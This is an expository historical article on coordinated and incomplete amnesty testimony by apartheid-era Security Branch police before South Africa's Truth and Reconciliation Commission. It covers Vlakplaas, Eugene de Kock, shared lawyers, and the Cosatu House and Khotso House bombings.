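# Coordinated testimony by apartheid security police who applied for amnesty

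## The Security Branch, Vlakplaas and the amnesty terms

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated killings, abductions, torture and severe ill-treatment committed during apartheid, the system of racial segregation and white minority rule that ended with the 1994 election. Parliament set up the Commission under the *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act, 1995*, with a mandate that reached back to March 1960. Under the Act, a person who fully disclosed a politically motivated crime could apply to the Commission's Amnesty Committee. Amnesty, if granted, protected the applicant from prosecution and civil claims for that crime.

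Most applicants from the state's side came from the Security Branch, the political police of the South African Police. They had usually worked in teams, and several members of a team would apply for amnesty for the same killing. When five policemen gave matching accounts of a death, the Committee had to work out whether the accounts matched because they were true or for some other reason, and whether all five had left out the same thing.

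### The chain of command

The Security Branch had its headquarters in Pretoria and, until 1992, nineteen regional divisions. Its commanding officer formally answered to the Commissioner of Police, but in practice he had direct access to the Minister of Law and Order. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* lists several operations in which the commanding officer and the minister seem to have dealt with each other directly. The Branch and the wider police were closely linked in any case, since most Commissioners had earlier commanded the Branch.

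Other officers could also authorise operations. The second-in-command did so when his chief was away, and so sometimes did Brigadier Willem Schoon, who headed Group C, the counter-terrorism group at headquarters. Divisional commanders appear to have chosen most of the targets inside South Africa. Applicants said they always sought approval from Pretoria for operations abroad, where a captured policeman was in far more danger. The officer in charge on the ground then had wide discretion over how to carry out the operation. An applicant who told the Committee he had acted on orders might therefore have meant orders from any of half a dozen people, some of them dead by the time he testified.

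Group C included a unit called C1, better known as Vlakplaas after its base, a 44-hectare farm outside Pretoria. Officially it rehabilitated former members of the liberation movements, chiefly the African National Congress (ANC) and its armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), but the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found no sign of this. The unit tracked guerrillas, ran covert operations across the border (mostly into Swaziland) and killed people inside the country, sometimes at the request of a regional division. Many of its white members had fought in Koevoet, the police counter-insurgency unit in Namibia. A few were former detectives who knew how to arrange the scene of an operation so that nobody would trace it to the security forces.

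The names of four Vlakplaas commanders recur in the amnesty cases. Captain Dirk Coetzee took command in August 1980 and left at the end of 1981. Captain Jan Coetzee succeeded him, and Jack Cronje took over in early 1983. Eugene de Kock joined the unit that year and later commanded it until 1993. Cronje left to run the Northern Transvaal division, so the men who later testified about different units had often served together.

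The former guerrillas at Vlakplaas were known as askaris. Some had defected, and others had changed sides after being captured or abducted and threatened with death. Several amnesty applications revealed that the police did kill prisoners who refused. Ephraim Mfalapitsa, who left the ANC and gave himself up in 1981, told the Committee that he had wanted to join neither side and that the police would not let him go. Askaris infiltrated activist groups and identified old comrades. De Kock ran a spy network among the askaris and kept them under electronic surveillance. After Dirk Coetzee and a Vlakplaas policeman, Butana Nofomela, talked publicly about the unit in 1989, their former colleagues grew more afraid that askaris would do the same. Members of the unit killed several askaris they distrusted. Only five askaris from Vlakplaas applied for amnesty, so the Committee had few accounts of the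 operations from their point of view.

### Habits that left few traces

Orders were almost always given verbally, with only one superior and one subordinate in the room, and written reports contained very little detail. Whether the two men later agreed or disagreed about an order, the Committee had nothing else to check their testimony against.

The wording of policy and orders was ambiguous. Policy documents and speeches of the mid-1980s referred to people whom the security forces should "eliminate", "take out" or "make a plan" with. De Kock testified that orders usually came in this form, and that to "go for a drive" with someone meant that the person would not return. Applicants of every rank said they had understood such phrases as orders to kill. Their superiors contested this at length; according to the SABC, the public broadcaster, General Johan Coetzee, a former Commissioner of Police,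 brought a list of dictionary definitions to one hearing. Long before anyone thought of an amnesty, the vagueness allowed commanders to say later that their men had misunderstood them.

A third habit was the rule of "need to know". Major Craig Williamson, who worked at headquarters, testified that anyone who kept asking questions would have had to leave. By his account, the rule also applied to senior officers and politicians, who needed to know the result of an operation "and nothing further". So a general who said that he had never known the details might well have been telling the truth, because he had avoided finding out. The daily situation reports likewise recorded incidents but omitted the Branch's part in them. Between February and May 1986, "unknown perpetrators" attacked the homes of some forty to fifty activists around Pretoria. In *The Former South African Government and its Security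 Forces*, the chapter of its final report on these applicants, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission thought that headquarters could not have missed what that meant.

An investigator who checked a confession against the scene or the docket was often relying on evidence that the confessor or a colleague had produced. After an ambush near Piet Retief in June 1988, in which a joint team killed four unarmed people, the police fired shots from inside the victims' car and planted weapons in it. The first investigating officer, Captain Frederick Pienaar, had taken part in the ambush. Northern Transvaal policemen laid bodies on landmines and detonated the mines to make it look as if the dead had blown themselves up. A sergeant from the same division admitted that he had taken part in an arson attack, then attended the scene as a policeman and deliberately destroyed evidence there. Parliament also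 expected gaps in the paper record, and section 4(d) of the Act required the Commission to find out which files and other articles people had destroyed to conceal violations.

### What an applicant had to disclose

The two main conditions for amnesty were that the act had a political objective and that the applicant disclosed all the relevant facts about it.

Sections 20(2) and 20(3) of the Act defined the political objective. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the standard form required each applicant to give details of that objective, of any benefit he had received, and of any order or any express or implied authority behind the act. The last item mattered a great deal to policemen, because without an order an applicant looked less like a servant of the state in a political conflict and more like a murderer.

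Section 20(1)(c) required full disclosure of all "relevant facts", and the Committee refused an application if the applicant's version was untruthful on a material point. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's account, the Committee took "relevant facts" to mean the facts of the particular incident for which the applicant sought amnesty. He had to describe his own role and everyone else's in planning and carrying out that incident, as well as what happened afterwards, including any concealment or destruction of evidence. He could keep silent about incidents that were not in his application.

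Critics objected that this let applicants choose what to reveal. A policeman could confess to a killing that prosecutors were already investigating and keep quiet about one that nobody was likely to uncover, even though the process was supposed to give as complete a picture of the past as possible. The Committee conceded that the criticism was "serious and substantial", but replied that it had read the law correctly and that the Act itself imposed the limits. It pointed out that the Commission could use its separate powers of investigation and subpoena on whatever the amnesty process left unresolved.

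The wording of the Act supports the Committee. Section 3 gives the Truth and Reconciliation Commission the task of establishing "as complete a picture as possible", while the passage on amnesty refers to relevant facts relating to particular acts. But the critics were right about the consequences. The Commission found, in its own chapter on the security forces, that in a number of instances applicants clearly chose not to apply for incidents in which they thought the state had little interest or little chance of a successful case. The Commission also could not correct the Committee if it thought a particular disclosure too thin, because section 5(e) barred it from reviewing any amnesty decision.

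### Who applied, and how the Committee heard them

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission counted 293 applicants from the former government's security forces. Of these, 229 had been policemen in the Security Branch at the time of the offence, 31 came from the army and none came from the National Intelligence Service. The count covers only matters in which the Committee gave a written decision, so it excludes people whose applications it rejected at the start for failing the most basic criteria. Eighty-one applicants came from Security Branch headquarters, including 47 from Vlakplaas: 35 white policemen, seven black policemen and five askaris. Forty-eight per cent of all Security Branch applications concerned incidents connected with De Kock, whose conviction in 1996 pushed many others to come forward.

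These men applied for amnesty for 550 incidents, and in the great majority of them there were several applicants of different ranks. The Committee had decided in 1996 to organise its work by incident so that it could deal with such groups together. The Act required a public hearing if the incident was a gross violation of human rights. The Committee had to notify the applicants, the victims, anyone whom an applicant had implicated and anyone else with an interest, and all of them had the right to attend and testify. Lawyers for the victims' families and for implicated persons cross-examined the applicants, and so did lawyers for other applicants when their clients' versions clashed. The Committee's evidence leaders and panel members also questioned the applicants.

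Applications stayed confidential until the hearing began, unless the Commission released them earlier. This gave little protection against copying. A lawyer who acted for six men had all six versions, and once a joint hearing opened, each applicant could listen to those who testified before him.

### Why accounts agree

Several confessions may agree because they are true, and in many of these cases that was surely the main reason. Four other causes can also produce agreement. They are easy to confuse, but they work differently.

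The simplest form of coordination is collusion, in which the men meet and agree on a story. Security Branch members had practice at this because they had given false evidence to inquests as a group. Policemen from the Far Northern Transvaal division applied for amnesty both for killing six MK members at Alldays in 1986 and for perjury at the inquest.

Applicants who share a lawyer can end up with matching accounts without anyone lying. A lawyer who drafts several applications for one incident will notice where they conflict and ask his clients about it, and the conflicts tend to disappear. The Committee's procedure did little to counteract this. Section 19 of the Act required the Committee to investigate every application but let it decide how far to go. By the Commission's own account, applications that a lawyer had helped to complete generally needed "only minimal investigation".

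Every man on an operation gained if the Committee believed that an order lay behind it, and each could see that without contacting the others. Sometimes one account suited both the operatives and their superiors. Adriaan Vlok, a former Minister of Law and Order, and two former Commissioners of Police maintained that the State Security Council, where ministers and security chiefs set policy, had never authorised killings, but they accepted that operatives could have "misunderstood" what it wanted. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission rejected this account, which it saw as an attempt to help the policemen get amnesty while clearing the people above them. Former police generals had also promised to back their men for authorised acts, which gave the men a reason to stay on good terms with the generals.

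Shared retelling is the most innocent cause of matching testimony and perhaps the hardest to detect. Captain van Jaarsveld of the Northern Transvaal division testified that the police officially followed a "need to know" rule but discussed operations at barbecues. After ten years of such talk, an officer may sincerely remember a detail he only heard from a friend. This talk also helped investigators a little, because more people knew about an operation than the rule allowed.

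All four causes can make a false statement look confirmed, and they can hide an omission at least as well. An account can be accurate, in that everything it says is true, and still be incomplete because something material is missing. Security Branch members knew how to exploit this difference. When members of Parliament asked about an askari who had killed an activist named Batandwa Ndondo, the police formally changed the askari's name so that the minister could say without lying that no such person worked for them.

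Seventeen members of the Eastern Transvaal division applied for amnesty for fifteen incidents. The Committee granted it in 38 instances and refused it outright in one. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission noticed that the men had applied only for operations carried out jointly with other divisions, mainly Vlakplaas, and for which the Committee already held someone else's application. An ANC list includes at least 52 Swaziland-based MK members killed by the enemy, and the seventeen men's applications account for fourteen of them. Other forces may have killed some of the other 38 members, and the seventeen men may have told the exact truth about all fifteen incidents. But under its reading of "relevant facts", the Committee could not refuse them amnesty for withholding anything else they knew.

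## From agreed denials to group applications, 1989 to 1997

In October 1989 Butana Nofomela, who was on death row for murdering a farmer, made a statement about the killings he had carried out for Vlakplaas. Dirk Coetzee, his former commander, confirmed the story a month later in the Afrikaans newspaper *Vrye Weekblad*. Early in 1990 President F. W. de Klerk appointed a commission of inquiry under Judge Louis Harms. The police denied that Vlakplaas carried out such operations, and members of the unit gave the Harms Commission false evidence to support the denial. Harms reported later that year that he had found no police hit squad at Vlakplaas. Nofomela and Coetzee had described murders to him and were right on the main point, but a larger number of policemen denied the murders, and Harms disbelieved the two men.

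### Preparing for the Harms Commission

De Kock described the preparations to the Amnesty Committee in May 1999, in testimony published as the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *De Kock Hearing 1* (1999). Vlakplaas held truckloads of weapons, about 80 per cent of them from the Eastern bloc, and no police register listed them. General Stadler warned De Kock that journalists were coming to see the farm. The police had already denied that Vlakplaas stored weapons, so De Kock's men moved them to a second covert property, called Daisy. Within a week or two Daisy's name had also become public, and the men moved the weapons again, to a police training base whose commander lent them two strongrooms. Members of the unit also spent days destroying registers and files.

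According to De Kock, police general Krappies Engelbrecht helped the men he was investigating for the Harms Commission. The most dangerous allegation for De Kock concerned Japie Maponya, whom his men had abducted and killed. A petrol register at the Krugersdorp police station would have shown that some of them were there on the day of the abduction. De Kock testified that Warrant Officer Willie Nortje removed the register and gave it to Engelbrecht, and that nobody ever found it. Engelbrecht also took a statement from Maponya's employer that Maponya had still been at work a day or two after the abduction. The judge at De Kock's trial later criticised Engelbrecht for not showing the employer the attendance register, which contradicted the statement.

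De Kock said the unit also kept killing people while the commission sat. He said that General Van Rensburg, by then the head of Group C, ordered an attack on the Chand family's house in Botswana, and that Engelbrecht was involved. De Kock also received an order to kill Brian Ngqulunga, an askari who had taken part in the murder of the lawyer Griffiths Mxenge and had threatened to go back to the ANC. Coetzee had described the Mxenge murder in public, and Ngqulunga could have confirmed his account.

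De Kock had reasons to accuse these officers, who were free while he was in prison, and he knew about the petrol register only from what he heard at his trial. Engelbrecht's lawyer postponed his cross-examination that day because much of the evidence about his client was new to him. The judge's criticism over the employer's statement is stronger support, because it came from a court that had heard the evidence on Maponya.

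De Kock spoke about moving weapons and destroying documents, but did not describe any rehearsal of witnesses. A denial may need little rehearsal. Ten men who all say nothing happened cannot contradict one another about the time, the car or who fired first. A cross-examiner can challenge them only with other evidence, so removing that evidence was most of what the denial required. Several men who confess to the same killing have a harder task, because each has to supply details that the others may remember differently.

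### The Piet Retief inquests

The Security Branch had used similar methods at inquests before 1989. In June 1988 policemen killed people in two ambushes near the town of Piet Retief, and after one ambush they planted weapons in the victims' car. At the inquest policemen gave false evidence that they had fired on armed guerrillas. The magistrate could check their statements only against a scene that they or their colleagues had arranged.

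Inquests took place into both shootings and another Vlakplaas operation at Chesterville, outside Durban. De Kock told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the press had covered all three and that policemen had investigated them. Nobody charged any of his men, and no senior officer asked why a unit meant to identify and arrest guerrillas kept shooting people. De Kock said that when an operation left evidence of the security forces' involvement, colleagues would amend affidavits and remove records. He said that in a later case, at Nelspruit, Engelbrecht helped take the statements so that the men would have no trouble at the inquest.

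De Kock learned from this that the state would do anything in its power to protect a policeman whom the evidence implicated. He said it was also protecting itself. Each man therefore had a strong reason to keep to the common story as long as the people who could prosecute him also wanted it maintained.

### De Kock loses his protection

After Coetzee's revelations, De Kock thought of resigning, but Engelbrecht and another general, Basie Smit, persuaded him that the trouble would pass. The police retired him in 1993 with a package of about R1 million. The contract, which Engelbrecht signed for the police, bound De Kock to keep his past work secret, and in return the state agreed to pay his costs in any criminal or civil case that arose from it. The state later sued him to recover what it had spent on his defence and won a judgment for what he called an "astronomical" amount.

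In March 1994, a second commission of inquiry, under Judge Richard Goldstone, issued a report implicating De Kock. He destroyed two trunks of documents, photographs and recordings about a week before the police arrested him that May. Former colleagues, including Andries van Heerden, testified at his trial. The court convicted him in 1996 on 89 charges, six of them murder, and sentenced him to two life terms plus 212 years.

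By this time a policeman could hope for indemnity if he told a prosecutor the truth, and risked a trial like De Kock's if he kept quiet. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission noted that a significant proportion of the black security force members who applied for amnesty had already given statements to an Attorney-General (a province's chief prosecutor), and that several were potential state witnesses. Their reasons for talking were unrelated to the generals, and some had talked before anyone could coordinate the amnesty applications.

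The trial also left a record that lawyers could use to test later confessions. When Van Heerden returned to the witness stand in September 1999, counsel for one of the applicants produced Van Heerden's evidence from De Kock's trial. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Amnesty Hearings* (1999), counsel pointed out that Van Heerden had not said at the trial that this applicant played any bigger role. Van Heerden had given the earlier version under oath and for a different purpose, so he had to explain any difference between the two.

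According to the Mail & Guardian's *Eugene hangs seniors out to dry* (1997), De Kock had realised by May 1996 that he could not escape prison, and he began giving prosecutors information about matters outside his own trial. That September, after his conviction, he told the court that the orders for his worst missions had come from the top. Green Left's *Apartheid rulers named* reported that he named two state presidents, four cabinet ministers and more than a dozen generals.

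The Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that security policemen would have preferred to stay silent, and said of De Kock that "it was largely he who broke the code of silence". The order of events suggests that the prosecutors deserve at least as much credit. They charged De Kock first, and his colleagues helped to convict him before he made his widest disclosures. In another volume of its report, the Commission accepts that it would have received far fewer applications without the prosecution.

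### The generals' conditional promise

Meanwhile, the former police generals were deciding how to deal with the amnesty process. Jan Wagener, a former state attorney (a government lawyer), urged General Johan van der Merwe to approach the Truth and Reconciliation Commission about former policemen's worries. Van der Merwe had commanded the Security Branch from 1986 to 1988 and the whole police force from 1990 to 1995. He spoke to the Commission and then called a meeting of former Security Branch members. According to the Commission, he assured them that the generals would back them for authorised acts in the course of duty.

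This condition gave an applicant a reason to say he had acted with authority, whether or not he had. Suppose a sergeant had killed an activist in 1986 after his captain told him to "make a plan". If he testified that the captain had meant murder and that headquarters approved of such killings, he would find it easier to show a political objective, and a general might confirm the policy. If he said he and the captain had decided on the murder by themselves, he would lose the generals' help and weaken his application. If he named a general who denied giving the order, he could expect the general's lawyer to cross-examine him. It was safest for him to claim authority from above and attribute it to someone who was dead or would agree.

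The generals also had a large say in what counted as authorised. Their orders had been verbal, and by 1996 most of the records that might have shown an operation was approved were gone. Colonel Roelf Venter of the Northern Transvaal division testified that headquarters had ordered him and others to destroy incriminating documents shortly before the 1994 election. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that the former state had destroyed "scores of tons" of classified records. In many cases, only the officer who had supposedly given an order could still confirm it.

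Van der Merwe may still have made the promise in good faith. The amnesty process depended on people coming forward, many policemen distrusted it, and their old commander was well placed to change their minds. A promise to confirm real orders was fair to subordinates who would otherwise take the blame alone, and the condition excluded men who had killed for private reasons. Three former heads of the Security Branch applied for amnesty themselves.

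Former army commanders advised their men differently from the police generals, and few soldiers applied for amnesty. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, former leaders of the South African Defence Force told its members not to apply for acts outside the country, because a South African amnesty would not protect them from foreign prosecutors. Former army members also ran the office that channelled soldiers' applications, and the Commission had a strong impression that it kept applications back. The police generals' approach probably produced more confessions, even if it also influenced their content.

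Van der Merwe publicly backed five officers from the Northern Transvaal division when they appeared before the Amnesty Committee in October 1996. The officers, Jack Cronje, Roelf Venter, Jacques Hechter, Wouter Mentz and Paul van Vuuren, had applied for amnesty for about forty killings. The Los Angeles Times' *6 in S. Africa Link Former Top Officials to Apartheid Crimes* reported that Van der Merwe appeared under subpoena but in support of the five. He testified that Adriaan Vlok had ordered the bombing of Khotso House, a church headquarters in Johannesburg, and that an earlier minister, Louis le Grange, had approved Van der Merwe's plan to supply ANC guerrillas with booby-trapped hand grenades, which killed eight people.

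This evidence put Van der Merwe at risk because he had not yet applied for amnesty. Alex Boraine, the Commission's deputy chairman, thought it "highly improbable" that a former police chief would invent such allegations. Van der Merwe's admissions made it much easier to believe that senior people had approved murder and sabotage. But the five men most needed to show that they had authority for killings of individual activists, and neither operation in the newspaper's report was one of those killings. Le Grange had died in 1991 and could not comment on the grenades.

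The five also made a joint statement. Their lawyer told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that they "seriously doubted" De Klerk's claim that his cabinet had known nothing of the killings, and Green Left quoted their appeal to "the previous government and our superiors to explain certain orders given to us". This appeal was in the interest of all five, whatever had happened in each of the forty killings.

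De Kock did not always follow this incentive. Sweet Sambo had died after an assault during interrogation at Komatipoort, and the local commander asked De Kock for help. De Kock told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that he went to General Engelbrecht's home, that Engelbrecht advised him to leave the matter to a post-mortem, and that he helped to get rid of the body anyway. He added that his superiors went along with the concealment afterwards. He seems to have considered an operation authorised if the police covered it up and punished nobody, even if no one had ordered it in advance.

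### De Kock's application

The deadline for amnesty applications was Saturday, 10 May 1997. Twenty minutes before the deadline, De Kock's lawyer, Schalk Hugo, had a 1,200-page document delivered to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's Johannesburg office. The Mail & Guardian reported that the document implicated more than a hundred senior policemen, soldiers, politicians and assassins, and gave far more detail about them than had come out at the trial. The Commission, however, counted De Kock among the first to apply. Judging by his case number, AM0066/96, he probably filed a first form in 1996 and the full text the next year.

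In the last days before the deadline, several former colleagues asked Hugo to see the document. Hugo said he told them to "mess off". He did not explain why they had asked, and their reasons may have differed. Amnesty covered only the acts a man applied for, so a policeman who had worked with De Kock for years had an honest reason to want to know which operations might now lead to a prosecution. He could also have used the same information to confess only to what De Kock had revealed, or to change his version to match De Kock's.

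The refusal made the first applications more independent of each other. A colleague who filed on 9 May had to guess what De Kock had written, so if their forms agreed on a detail that had not come out at the trial, the agreement deserved some weight. By 1999, however, the Committee had given the lawyers in the De Kock cases bundles of documents that included his application and a supplementary affidavit, and other applicants could read his version before they testified. The original forms were therefore better evidence than the hearing testimony of what each man would have said on his own.

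Some critics thought that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission relied too much on De Kock. In *The Truth about the Truth Commission*, Anthea Jeffery questioned its finding that policemen had conspired to arm the Inkatha Freedom Party, a rival of the ANC. She objected that De Kock's evidence against other people was untested hearsay. He had supplied the party with weapons, she argued, but this did not prove that others were guilty.

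Her objection also applies to some of De Kock's testimony about orders from the top. He testified that President P. W. Botha had ordered a raid into Lesotho in December 1985. De Kock had written the plan by hand in red ink, and Schoon passed it to Van der Merwe, who was on his way to a Security Council meeting. Two or three hours later De Kock got the papers back with approval. Someone at the meeting had presumably agreed, but De Kock was not there to hear whether Botha did. According to Hugo, De Kock also wanted to expose the people who had let him take the blame, and perhaps to bring a few of them down. But his information had stood up in court at least once, when prosecutors used it to help convict several policemen in the Motherwell bombing case.

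De Kock's confession exposed policemen in many parts of the country, well beyond his own unit, Vlakplaas. Of the Security Branch applications, 48 per cent were connected with him. If that figure is a share of the applicants, it comes to about 110 people, more than sixty of whom must have served outside Vlakplaas. He explained that these links existed because the unit's main task was to help other branches. It also solved their problems, for example by supplying explosives to destroy the body of a man who had died in custody. The 48 per cent does not show how many people applied because of him. Some would have come forward anyway, and any honest list of Security Branch crimes would have included many that involved Vlakplaas.

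### Lawyers with several clients

By the time the Committee heard the first group of De Kock's applications in 1999, a few lawyers represented most of the policemen concerned. The table lists the main groups, based on the hearing of 24 May and a transcript of 14 June by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1999).

| Counsel | Clients |
|---|---|
| Hattingh, instructed by Hugo | De Kock and Warrant Officer Simon Radebe |
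| Lamey | Nortje, Klopper, Willemse and Bosch |
| Booyens | Baker, Bellingan and Tait |
| Cornelius | Britz, Snyman, Vermeulen and Flores |
| Visser, instructed by the firm Wagener Muller | Brigadier Schoon; also Vlok, Generals Johan Coetzee, Van der Merwe and Steyn, and four other officers whom De Kock had implicated |
| Wagener | General Engelbrecht and Colonel Grobbelaar |

Applicants shared lawyers with others whose interests matched their own. De Kock had different counsel from the commanders he accused, nearly all of whom used Visser or Wagener. This grouping is what proper legal conduct would produce, since a lawyer should not act for two people whose versions clash. Matching evidence from one lawyer's clients therefore does not prove that the lawyer coordinated it, because the clients may already have agreed.

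De Kock's testimony shows how a detail could pass between two clients. His counsel asked whether an askari named Mabotha had taken his weapon with him when he defected. De Kock could not remember, but said that Radebe, "who is also a client", had refreshed his memory by confirming it. He added that he had no independent recollection. Without that remark, the Committee would have heard the same fact from two witnesses without knowing that only one remembered it. Radebe supported De Kock on other matters too. At the hearing on the Chesterville killings, Radebe and Nofomela each insisted that he had driven the attackers' minibus, and Radebe's evidence corroborated De Kock's.

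Counsel often read out the facts and asked the witness to confirm them. On 31 August 1999, Cornelius led an applicant named Swart through his evidence this way (Truth and Reconciliation Commission, 1999). Swart answered "That is correct" each time he was asked to confirm that he had belonged to Vlakplaas, that two shared bundles described the unit's activities, and that his own written application was correct. Hattingh had questioned De Kock in much the same way. The method saved time and was not dishonest, but when several witnesses agreed to sentences that lawyers had drafted, their agreement was weak evidence of what each of them remembered.

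The Committee encouraged some of this sharing. It held two meetings with the lawyers before the De Kock hearings and decided to hear the general evidence about Vlakplaas once, transcribe it and circulate it to later panels. At one of the meetings Wagener, who represented one of the generals De Kock accused, handed everyone a paper called "General background". Visser described it as a very brief summary of evidence the Committee had already accepted, in Cronje's case, about the political conflict. De Kock testified that he had studied the paper and that it broadly applied to him, so part of his account of the background came from the general's lawyer. Nobody had hidden this, and much of the history was not in dispute, but later applicants who repeated it were not confirming it independently.

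Other parts of De Kock's evidence were clearly unscripted. While accepting responsibility for his subordinates, he mentioned that members of Vlakplaas had been involved in the death of an ANC member in Natal after the man gave evidence in Amanzimtoti. He named two of the policemen, one of them a Sergeant Bosch, and said that he had only just remembered the matter and had not cleared it with his lawyers. This makes it unlikely that lawyers controlled everything he said.

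Wagener was evidently still working with Van der Merwe years after most of the amnesty cases were over. A police investigator, Leask, told a commission of inquiry in 2026 that Van der Merwe had contacted him in 2004, offering evidence for a criminal case against ANC leaders. According to Daily Maverick (2026), Van der Merwe and the generals' lawyer, whom it calls Wagenaar, told Leask that they had obtained documents and statements, which the lawyer was working on. Neither man contacted Leask again.

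### Applications that followed investigations

Many applicants came forward only after someone else had exposed the incident. The Northern Transvaal officers applied after the Attorney-General of the Transvaal had investigated their division at length. Officers in the Eastern Cape applied once prosecutors were investigating the disappearance of the PEBCO Three and the murder of the Cradock Four, two groups of activists. Members of the Port Natal division applied after the Goldstone Commission and the Natal Attorney-General had looked into their activities. The Eastern Transvaal applications were all for joint operations already before the Committee.

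An honest man had good reasons to wait. Policemen distrusted a process that a new ANC government had set up, and it might have taken an investigation to convince them that they needed amnesty. A joint operation also had more participants, so it was more likely that one would apply and the rest would have to respond. Some men feared civil claims, and amnesty protected them from those too. The widow of a man who died in the Nelspruit operation had sued De Kock and won. Some of the men who applied for amnesty for a single exposed killing may have taken part in no others.

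The Truth and Reconciliation Commission did not think these reasons explained everything. Members of the Civil Cooperation Bureau, a covert army unit, applied for amnesty for only a handful of incidents in the Western Cape, although the Commission knew they had operated much more widely inside and outside the country.

The gap was harder to measure for the regional divisions of the Security Branch, but De Kock's evidence suggests that there was one. He had sent weapons to branches in Durban, Soweto, East London, Cape Town and the Eastern Transvaal, and he believed that they used the Eastern bloc weapons for their own operations, about which he knew nothing. The requests from Durban came around midnight or one in the morning, and he suspected that the branch asked for more than it needed so that it would not have to call him the next time. De Kock at first kept a register of these deliveries,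 which would have given investigators somewhere to look for killings that nobody had confessed to, but he later destroyed it.

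## The minister and the generals: the Cosatu House and Khotso House bombings

In July 1998 Adriaan Vlok, Minister of Law and Order from December 1986 to August 1991, appeared before the Amnesty Committee in Pretoria with more than thirty former policemen, seeking amnesty for three operations. Early on 7 May 1987 the police blew up Cosatu House, the Johannesburg headquarters of the Congress of South African Trade Unions (Cosatu). In July 1988 they made bomb threats and planted small explosive devices at cinemas to stop people from seeing *Cry Freedom*, a film about the activist Steve Biko. On 31 August 1988 they blew up Khotso House, also in Johannesburg, where the South African Council of Churches had its offices.

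For both bombings, Vlok gave the order to General van der Merwe, who then headed the Security Branch. Van der Merwe passed it to Brigadier Schoon, who passed it to De Kock. De Kock worked with Gerrit Erasmus, the divisional commander in Johannesburg. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's transcript, one advocate, Visser, represented Vlok, Van der Merwe, Schoon, Erasmus and eight other applicants. De Kock had his own lawyer, Hugo. P. W. Botha, the former president, neither applied for amnesty nor testified, but he sent counsel, Penzhorn, to question the men who named him. The most contentious issue at the hearing was what Schoon had said to De Kock, the first man in the chain of command whom Visser did not represent.

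Visser proposed that Vlok should testify first, and nobody objected. The chairman had gathered from the written applications that the instructions started with Vlok, and said that with him as the "foundation stone", "the others will all fit into that". Every subordinate would therefore hear the minister's version before giving his own. Two days later Visser asked Schoon whether he agreed with what Vlok and Van der Merwe had said about the political background. In the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Amnesty Hearing* (1998), Schoon replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and had seen things the same way, "but not in such good language".

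### Who ordered the attack on Cosatu House

Vlok said that a railway strike had persuaded him to act. Informers reported that people in Cosatu House were planning arson and sabotage and had tortured workers who refused to strike, but were too frightened to testify in court. Vlok and Van der Merwe met in Vlok's office, concluded that they had run out of legal options and decided to damage the building so badly that nobody could use it. Vlok insisted that nobody should die and left the rest to Van der Merwe.

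The next day Cosatu's lawyer asked what Botha had known. Vlok told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that he had not informed Botha before or after the explosion, and that Botha had never asked him about it. A Committee member, Gcabashe, asked how a minister could commit a crime on this scale and account to nobody. Vlok answered that if he had told the president or the State Security Council, they would all have had to apply for amnesty too. Gcabashe pointed out that he could not have foreseen an amnesty process in 1987. His answer makes more sense if he meant that he wanted to keep his colleagues out of a crime, the reason he later gave for not telling the minister responsible for labour.

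De Kock testified that he asked Schoon where the order came from, and that Schoon named Botha. Schoon remembered telling him only that it came "from the top". When Hugo put De Kock's version to him, Schoon said he could not remember naming Botha but would not dispute it. Shortly afterwards he told Botha's counsel that, as far as he knew, nobody had mentioned the president's name.

Witnesses easily confused the two bombings. De Kock remembered a helicopter survey of Cosatu House, for example, while Schoon remembered a flight over Khotso House the following year. De Kock seems to have been right that a policeman named Meyer drove Schoon to a safe house before the Cosatu House attack. Meyer had applied for amnesty for Khotso House, but after listening to the other witnesses he asked the Truth and Reconciliation Commission to change his application to Cosatu House. He had realised that Schoon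 did not know the way to the safe house on that trip, and that Schoon would have known it by 1988. Meyer was Visser's client, so he had no obvious reason to help De Kock, but his correction does not settle what Schoon said about Botha.

The Committee did not settle where the order came from either. In its Cosatu House ruling, one of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Decisions*, it found both versions plausible. It called the origin of the order a "material factor" in judging whether Vlok, Van der Merwe and Schoon had made full disclosure, but decided that it was not material enough to bar anyone from amnesty. The Commission's *Vlok and 22 Former Security Police Members Granted Amnesty* (1999) announced the result that December.

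This was reasonable for the junior men, who had acted on De Kock's order regardless of who had originally authorised it. It is harder to defend for Vlok, because if De Kock's version was true, Vlok had concealed a president's part in a bombing. The Committee had only De Kock's hearsay against the denials of three men who shared an advocate. But Vlok had already named Botha as the source of the Khotso House order, so it is not obvious why he would have protected Botha in the Cosatu House case.

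### Botha's instruction about Khotso House

Vlok testified that Botha asked him to stay behind after a State Security Council meeting in Cape Town early in June 1988. The police believed that guerrillas used Khotso House to hide, collect money and store weapons, and Botha wanted to know within a week what they would do about it. When Vlok returned, the two men considered legal measures, such as banning the Council of Churches, and rejected them all. Vlok said he clearly remembered Botha telling him "you must make that building unusable" and adding that nobody must be killed. Botha did not tell him how to do it, but Vlok had no doubt that he would have to break the law.

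Van der Merwe had described this order in public in October 1996. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported his evidence that Vlok had said the orders came from Botha "personally". The Independent's *SA truth inquiry set to subpoena PW Botha* reported that Botha had directly ordered the bombing. The Committee heard a narrower version in 1998. Vlok agreed with Botha's counsel that Botha had never told him to blow up the building, and said he and Van der Merwe had chosen explosives. Schoon also attributed the explosives to Van der Merwe. Botha had admitted in writing that he told Vlok to make the building unusable, but denied telling him to use explosives. The Committee recorded this in its Khotso House ruling, also among the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Decisions*.

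The word "unusable" suited both men, because it gave Vlok a presidential instruction without making Botha responsible for a bomb. They also had a chance to discuss it when Vlok visited Botha in the second half of 1996, before filing his application, to ask whether he could break his oath of secrecy. Vlok told him which incidents he would describe. But Van der Merwe was already using similar words that October. Green Left quoted him as saying that the damage had to be such that the building "could no longer be utilised". The two accounts may well agree because that is roughly what Botha said.

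Botha's denial clears him of little in any case. Vlok said he told Botha afterwards that the police had carried out his order, and remembered Botha congratulating him in the State Security Council. Penzhorn had searched the Council's minutes and found no record of the congratulations. Vlok replied that the minutes normally recorded only decisions.

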